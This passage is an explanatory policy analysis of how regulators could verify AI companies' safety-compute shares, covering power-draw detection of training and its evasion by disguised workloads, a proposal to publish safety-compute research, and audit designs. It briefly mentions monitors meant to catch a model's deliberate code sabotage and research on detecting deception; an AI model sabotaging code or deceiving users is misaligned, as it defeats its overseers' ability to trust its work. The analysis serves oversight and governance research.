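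The detection rate again fell when training was disguised. The most effective disguise escaped detection in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but at least 87 percent of the runs using it were detected within a day. In small experiments, training disguised this way needed 93 percent more compute to reach the same result.

All the site readings came from a simulation, because companies don't publish measurements of whole data centres. Kimpson, Baker and Graham based the training part of the simulation on published figures, but they devised the inference part themselves and have not compared it with real readings. Some data centres may also store energy to smooth their demand on the grid, and a meter between the grid and the storage would detect less of the rhythm.

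The program detects a rhythm, and other work can have a similar one. In a further test, Kimpson and colleagues used three versions of a classifier on five loads that were not training:

- a training run that discards its results
- the calculation of gradients (the adjustments a model would need) without applying them
- a repetitive program unrelated to AI
- a regular fluctuation caused by the chips' power controls
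- inference requests that arrive in regular bursts

Every version classified all five as training in at least 97 percent of cases. The paper also warns that bulk evaluation, in which a model answers a large batch of questions, may have the same kind of cycle.

Testing a model for dangerous behaviour often involves bulk evaluation, and some interpretability methods calculate gradients without changing the model. Classifying work from a site's power readings could therefore mislabel a good deal of safety research as training, even when the company had logged it correctly.

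Safety experiments may also be too small to detect from power use. In the simulation, one dominant workload made up 90 percent of the load, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning runs shared the remaining 10 percent. The smaller runs were present whether the dominant workload was training or inference, so the program had to identify the dominant workload despite them. The example safety team has 3.6 percent of the cluster's capacity, so its experiments would be part of that background load.

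### How much computation a power reading leaves open

It would help an auditor more if the power reading also gave the amount of computation. The relation between them is

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead.

The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, none of which a meter can measure. If one job needs twice as much energy per operation as another, it does half as many operations at the same power. An auditor who knows only the power and the declared work therefore can't rule out some undeclared work. Leaving aside overhead and the chip's maximum speed, the limit is

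undeclared operations ≤ declared operations × (r₂ − r₁) ÷ r₀,

where r₁ and r₂ are the lowest and highest plausible energy per declared operation, and r₀ is the lowest for an undeclared one. Suppose the declared work takes up 60 percent of a machine's capacity, r₁ and r₀ are 1 unit of energy, and r₂ is 1.5. Undeclared work could then take up another 30 percent of capacity. If the auditor re-runs some of the declared work and finds that r₁ is 1.2 and r₂ is 1.25, the limit falls to 3 percent.

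Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these ranges on Nvidia's A100, a chip older than the H100. In the worst case, power readings could not rule out hidden computation equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. With re-runs of the declared work and the tightest other restrictions they considered, the undetectable amount fell to 5.9 percent. If that held for the example cluster, hidden work equal to about 99,000 GPU-hours a week could go undetected, more than the safety team's 60,000.

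### What power readings add to a safety claim

Power readings are most useful for checking idle time. In the example week, the company logged no running job for 480,000 of the cluster's 1,680,000 GPU-hours, or 29 percent. If 200,000 of those hours were actually unlogged capabilities work, the company would report that safety took 5.0 percent of working time when the true share was 4.3 percent. An auditor who took 1,000 readings with an ordinary meter, at random times on random chips, could measure the idle fraction to within about 3 percentage points. The hidden work would make the measured fraction 12 points lower than the logged one, so the auditor would detect it.

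Power readings can also test whether chips logged as serving customers were training models. This matters for figures like Anthropic's 6 percent, which is safety's share of research and development compute. A company that moved training runs from the research total to the customer total would raise that share. A monitor on the customer-serving chips could detect the training, but not research done by querying a finished model, because serving customers is also inference.

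Power readings are almost useless for telling safety research from capabilities research, because both involve training models and running finished ones. Training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons could differ from training it to write better code only in the data used. Scher and Thiergart expect high-level readings such as power to be "data agnostic", so a model answering questions about sport should produce much the same readings as when it answers questions about cybersecurity. None of the three detection studies tried to separate safety experiments from capabilities experiments. Their methods rely on differences in how chips calculate, and safety and capabilities training runs may not differ in that way.

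## The proposal to publish all research done on safety compute

Even with power readings and signed certificates, someone must still judge what the work was for. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a way to avoid most of that judgement. Companies would reserve a minimum share of their compute for safety research and publish the code and results of nearly everything they ran on that share. An auditor would check that the company had published the work, without having to decide whether it was safety research.

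The group calls this transparent safety compute. It responds to the problem that much research makes models both safer and more capable.

### Work that serves both ends

Training on human feedback is the best-known example. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. This can teach a model to refuse to help with a crime. It also makes the model a better assistant, because people prefer answers that are correct and well written as well as harmless.

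Interpretability researchers might find a pattern inside a model that appears when the model deceives a user, or one that explains why it makes mistakes in long calculations. A colleague could use the second finding to improve the product. Nobody knows at the start of an experiment which finding it will produce, so a label assigned in advance can record only what the team intended.

In automated oversight, one model checks another's work. A model trained to find deliberate sabotage in computer code will probably find ordinary bugs too. A company can then use the checker's results to train a better programming model, with little change to the checker.

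An auditor who read the code, data and research plan for any of these projects would still have to decide whether it counts as safety research. The company also knows much more about the work than the auditor does, and the AI Futures Project gives this as a reason not to rely on a regulator's judgement.

### What safety benchmarks measured in 2024

Measurement might settle some of these cases. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether safety benchmarks, which are standard scored tests, measure anything different from general capability.

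They collected the results of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and logic. From these they calculated one capabilities score per model,

capabilities score = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w₁₂b₁₂,

where each b is the model's result on one benchmark, rescaled so that all twelve are comparable. A statistical method called principal component analysis chose the weights, w, that best separated the models from each other. This one score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in their results. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent means the same order, and zero means no relation.

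Two of the benchmarks measure how well a model satisfies human preferences, a common definition of alignment. In Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In MT-Bench, language models grade the answers to 80 questions by criteria meant to match what people prefer.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench with the capabilities score | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena with the capabilities score | 62.1% |
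| Capability benchmarks with each other, on average | 67.5% |
| Mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two American school tests | 81.5% |

Scores on the two alignment benchmarks correlated with general capability about as closely as scores on capability benchmarks correlated with each other. They also correlated with training compute, at 79.8 and 61.5 percent. A company could therefore train a larger model, get a higher score and advertise the result as progress on safety.

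Ren and colleagues also report the case for alignment research, whose defenders distinguish what a system can do from how well people can direct it and fear that a capable system could pursue the wrong goal in a new situation. Ren and colleagues answer that if such failures persist as models improve, the existing alignment benchmarks do not capture them. This criticism of the benchmarks does not settle whether a particular alignment project makes models more capable.

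The study's models date from 2024 or earlier, so its correlations describe that period. Still, Ren and colleagues found it difficult to predict which benchmarks would be independent of capability. An auditor who judges a project by how its plan sounds could easily get this wrong too.

An auditor could adapt their method to a single project by comparing a model's capabilities score before and after the work. If training makes a model refuse many more dangerous requests without changing its capabilities score, the company has a good case for calling the project safety research. The comparison would miss the effects of much interpretability research, which may leave the model being studied unchanged but help engineers build a better one a year later.

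### Counting what the companies publish

For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 entries from Google DeepMind's publication index. Finke used one of Google's Gemini models to estimate, from the titles alone, the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. By this measure, safety's share of publications had fallen steadily at Anthropic, risen at OpenAI and risen slightly at DeepMind. The companies' margins of error overlapped or nearly did.

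Readers soon pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its alignment posts on a separate website that Finke's program had not searched, so some of the decline may reflect where the company publishes. They also noted that DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research that has little to do with its language models. Another reader objected that companies rarely publish work that improves their leading models. Finke acknowledged that the count also gives a short blog post the same weight as a long paper.

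Selective publication can greatly distort estimates of safety's share of compute. Suppose a company runs 10 safety projects and 90 capabilities projects, and publishes 8 of the safety projects and 12 of the capabilities projects. Safety makes up 40 percent of its publications but only 10 percent of its projects. If the average capabilities project uses five times as much compute as the average safety project, safety's share of the compute is about 2 percent.

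The AI Futures Project would also have auditors look at publications, but the auditors would start from the company's log, which records the GPU-hours used for each publication.

### How transparent safety compute would work

The regulator would begin with a minimum of about 5 percent of a company's compute. The AI Futures Project suggests starting this low so that the damage would be tolerable even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities research. The regulator would adjust the rules until the compute was producing safety research without much capabilities progress, and then raise the minimum to perhaps 25 percent. A company could also comply by donating compute to outside AI safety nonprofits. The AI Futures Project credits the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger with inspiring the proposal.

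By default, the company would publish the results of every workload it ran on safety compute, along with the code. A list agreed in advance would exempt some code, such as code that reveals the architecture of the company's models. Researchers who wanted to withhold more would have to convince an outside auditor in each case. The auditor would have the complete records and would be instructed to make sure that any capabilities progress was public.

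A program could do much of the checking. For each job in the transparent budget, it could take the hash of the code from the company's log and look for published code with the same hash. Redacted code would have a different hash, so the auditor would have to compare those files with the originals.

In the example cluster, suppose the safety team used 60,000 GPU-hours in a week. The company published all the work from 48,000 of those hours and, with approved redactions, the work from another 9,000. It had not yet published the work from the remaining 3,000. Its transparent share would be 57,000 out of 1,680,000 GPU-hours, or 3.4 percent. The auditor could calculate this without judging any of the experiments published in full.

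### What a company gains from shared research

A company that discovers a better training method normally keeps it secret and profits from the better model until its rivals catch up. If it made the discovery on transparent compute, it would pay for all the experiments and its rivals would get the method free. The AI Futures Project expects this to remove the incentive to use the compute for capabilities research. Flagrant violations would also be easy to notice, because anyone could read the code.

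The argument about cost is weaker than it looks, because a company subject to the minimum must spend the compute on published work of some kind. It pays for the chips whatever it runs on them, so it only has to choose between projects. It would gain more from capabilities research if

g − r > v,

where g is what the company gains from using the result, r is what it loses because rivals use the result too, and v is what the best available safety project is worth to it. Suppose a training method would earn the company $50 million, rivals using the same method would cost it $30 million, and the safety project is worth $5 million to its business. The company would be $15 million better off doing the capabilities research. If sharing the method cost it $60 million, it would choose the safety project.

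Publication is therefore a good deterrent when rivals can quickly copy a result and win customers with it. It would do little to deter a company whose result depends on data or hardware that only it has, or one that publishes its training methods anyway. The rule would also need a short deadline, because six months of exclusive use may be most of what a new method is worth, and a delay that long would weaken the deterrent.

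Rivals abroad could also read the published research. The AI Futures Project favours publishing almost all AI research under an international agreement, but considers this less desirable for the United States acting alone, so its domestic proposal covers only safety research. It adds that how desirable wider publication would be for the United States alone depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the secrets anyway.

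### Redactions and lost relevance

Some of the most useful safety research involves a company's newest models and the software around them. For example, a team may want to know whether its monitoring system would catch sabotage by a model the company is about to release. Publishing the full experiment could reveal how the model works. The team could test an older, public model instead, but a monitoring system that works on that model might fail on the new one.

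Stricter publication rules make the minimum easier to enforce and discourage capabilities research more strongly, but they can also push safety researchers away from the systems that matter most. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this trade-off and says it is unsure which arrangement is best.

Redactions reduce this problem but bring back part of the original one, because an auditor who has to make sure that no capabilities progress stays secret must be able to recognise it. If researchers ask for redactions in 3 projects out of 30, the auditor has to judge only those three. But they will often be the projects closest to the next product, where safety and capabilities research are hardest to separate.

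Other results are too dangerous to publish. A team that tests whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon should not post the successful prompts and answers. The auditor would have to approve redactions for such work even when it contains no trade secrets.

Outside scrutiny depends heavily on who controls the redactions, as an earlier attempt shows. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, a METR employee describes how METR prepared its Frontier Risk Report on AI companies. The companies answered METR's questions and could redact the information as they saw fit. For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss all of it. When the group could finally talk to more people, those people raised many considerations that the group had not thought of. METR also had to explain in advance how each piece of information it wanted to publish was relevant to the risk.

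The AI Futures Project's rule would reverse that burden by making publication the default and requiring the company to get the auditor's approval to withhold anything beyond the agreed exceptions. Planned Obsolescence would welcome complete openness about AI research but calls it "a very tall order", since companies would have to give up extremely valuable intellectual property. They would give up much less by publishing only the research done on safety compute.

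### Harmless work that nobody needs

A company could also meet the minimum with useless research. It could run the same harmless test on every old model it has, publish millions of answers and pass the audit. Having to publish discourages valuable capabilities research because rivals would benefit from it, but the company has no competitive reason to avoid research that is useless to rivals.

The temptation grows as the minimum rises. Five percent of the example cluster is 84,000 GPU-hours a week, 1.4 times what its safety team uses. Twenty-five percent is 420,000 GPU-hours, seven times what the team uses. If the company cannot hire experienced safety researchers fast enough to use the extra compute, the easiest way to fill the quota is to make existing experiments bigger.

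Publication offers some protection against pointless experiments, since outside researchers could point them out. Donating the compute to a nonprofit with its own research plans could work better, because the nonprofit would have reason to use it well. A regulator could also ask a panel of specialists to rate a random sample of projects, much as panels assess proposals for time on public supercomputers. The panel would have to judge quality, but it could do so from the published material, without access to the company.

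### One project under two rules

Dean and Larsen, by contrast, classify mixed work by its effect on capabilities. They admit that a precise definition is hard and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact line matters little as long as companies can't use non-capabilities compute in ways that greatly improve capabilities.

The definitions leave some room for argument. Capabilities compute includes anything with "any positive capabilities effects", but non-capabilities research may have "minimal capabilities externalities", meaning very small side effects on capabilities. A project with a tiny positive side effect on capabilities would fit both definitions, so an auditor would need to choose which one to apply.

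Suppose 20,000 of the safety team's 60,000 GPU-hours went to training a model that checks code for sabotage and also finds ordinary bugs. The other 40,000 hours went to published research with no effect on capabilities. The table shows the team's share of the cluster's 1,680,000 GPU-hours under both rules. It also covers three other possible uses of the same 20,000 hours.

| Use of the 20,000 GPU-hours | Share under the publication rule | Share under Dean and Larsen's rule |
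|---|---|---|
| Code checker, published | 3.6% | 2.4% |
| Code checker, kept secret | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Better programming model with no safety purpose, published | 3.6% | 2.4% |
| Test for deception with no effect on capabilities, kept secret | 2.4% | 3.6% |

The publication rule gives full credit for a programming model with no safety purpose, unless the auditor treats it as a flagrant violation. It gives no credit for a secret test for deception, even though the test may be excellent safety research. Dean and Larsen's rule handles both projects more sensibly, but only if the auditor judges their effects correctly. That rule also gives the code checker no credit, however much sabotage it would prevent.

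The difference comes from the aims of the two proposals. Dean and Larsen want to limit capabilities research, so they count doubtful work towards the limit. The AI Futures Project wants companies to do a minimum amount of safety research and accepts that this will include some capabilities research. If a regulator adopted both rules, the published code checker would count towards both the safety minimum and the capabilities limit. A company could then exceed the limit by doing research to meet the minimum.

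### Auditors who judge the work directly

The AI Futures Project considers another design competitive with its own. In that design, the research could stay private, and outside auditors would verify that the company was using the compute for safety research. They would also estimate how much the company would gain by building any capabilities insights into its leading models. The regulator would adjust the minimum based on that estimate.

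This design would let researchers work on the newest models without revealing them to rivals, and it would let auditors refuse to count useless work. Auditors would also look for the side effects that the publication rule mostly does not address.

Auditors could estimate how much a safety finding helps capabilities research by having the company train two small models, one with the finding and one without it. Suppose the model with the finding reaches the same capabilities score with 2 percent less compute. If capabilities research uses 500,000 GPU-hours a week and the saving applies to all of it, the company saves 10,000 GPU-hours a week. If the safety project used 20,000 GPU-hours, the company would recover them in two weeks, and the auditors would have good reason to question whether the project should count as safety research. The estimate could be wrong, since a method that helps a small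 model may not help a large one.

The design depends heavily on the auditors' skill and independence. They would have to understand research in which the company's staff are the leading experts, and those staff might disagree about the research's purpose. Discussing auditors who assess risk, the AI Futures Project warns that nobody can prove a judgement call was biased, whereas a breach of a compute rule is more "black-and-white". The same worry applies here, although publishing an explanation of each decision would help.

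Checking publication would not be enough for some policies. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) lists what a regulator must observe under several proposals for slowing AI development. Under minimum shares, the regulator needs to see how companies classify their compute and what safety research they publish. During a pause in which freed compute goes to safety, the regulator must know that dedicated capabilities research has stopped and that the safety compute is doing safety research. A capabilities experiment would break such a pause even if the company published it.

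### How much safety research advances capabilities

The AI Futures Project's own forecast includes an allowance for side effects. It assumes that companies use 70 percent of their compute for customers, 25 percent for transparent safety research and 5 percent for capabilities research. It also assumes that the safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would. In general,

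effective capabilities share = c + λs,

where c is the share for capabilities research, s is the share for safety research, and λ is how much an hour of safety research advances capabilities compared with an hour of capabilities research. The group's assumption makes λ equal to 0.2, so the effective share is 5 + 0.2 × 25, or 10 percent. If λ were 0.5, it would be 17.5 percent.

Publication could make the effect larger, because every company would benefit from the others' findings. Suppose four companies of equal size each produce findings worth 5 percentage points of capabilities compute. Each gains 5 points if the findings stay secret and could gain up to 20 if all four companies publish, though overlap between the findings would reduce this. So although publication deters deliberate capabilities research, it also spreads accidental progress further.

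A second paper by Gan, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), examines how much these side effects matter to a regulator who must set compute shares in advance. It models one company that divides its compute among customers, capabilities research and safety research. The regulator chooses fixed shares without knowing how safety research works, and must limit both what customers lose and how long AI development is delayed. Gan tests these shares under 13 sets of assumptions about safety research and compares them with the fixed shares a fully informed regulator would have chosen.

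In the ten cases where safety research does not advance capabilities, the regulator's uninformed choice raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points over the informed choice. In the cases where it does, the increase is much larger, reaching 5.90 points in one of Gan's main scenarios. Knowing in advance whether safety research advances capabilities would eliminate that increase, while knowing whether the research was unproductive would not reduce it.

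When safety research also speeds up capabilities, the same fixed shares of compute delay development and burden customers less than the regulator had allowed for. A regulator that doesn't know this misses the opportunity to use that slack for more safety research.

The model's numbers are illustrations based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. Gan does not present the numbers as estimates. The model also assumes that the regulator could learn about side effects perfectly and at no cost, which no real auditor could do. Even so, the model gives a reason to measure λ under any rule with fixed shares, including the publication rule.

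The AI Futures Project recommends a pilot with a minimum of 5 to 20 percent, partly to work out the details of publication. The pilot could also provide the first measurements of λ. Researchers outside the companies could train small models with and without the published findings and measure how much compute the findings saved.
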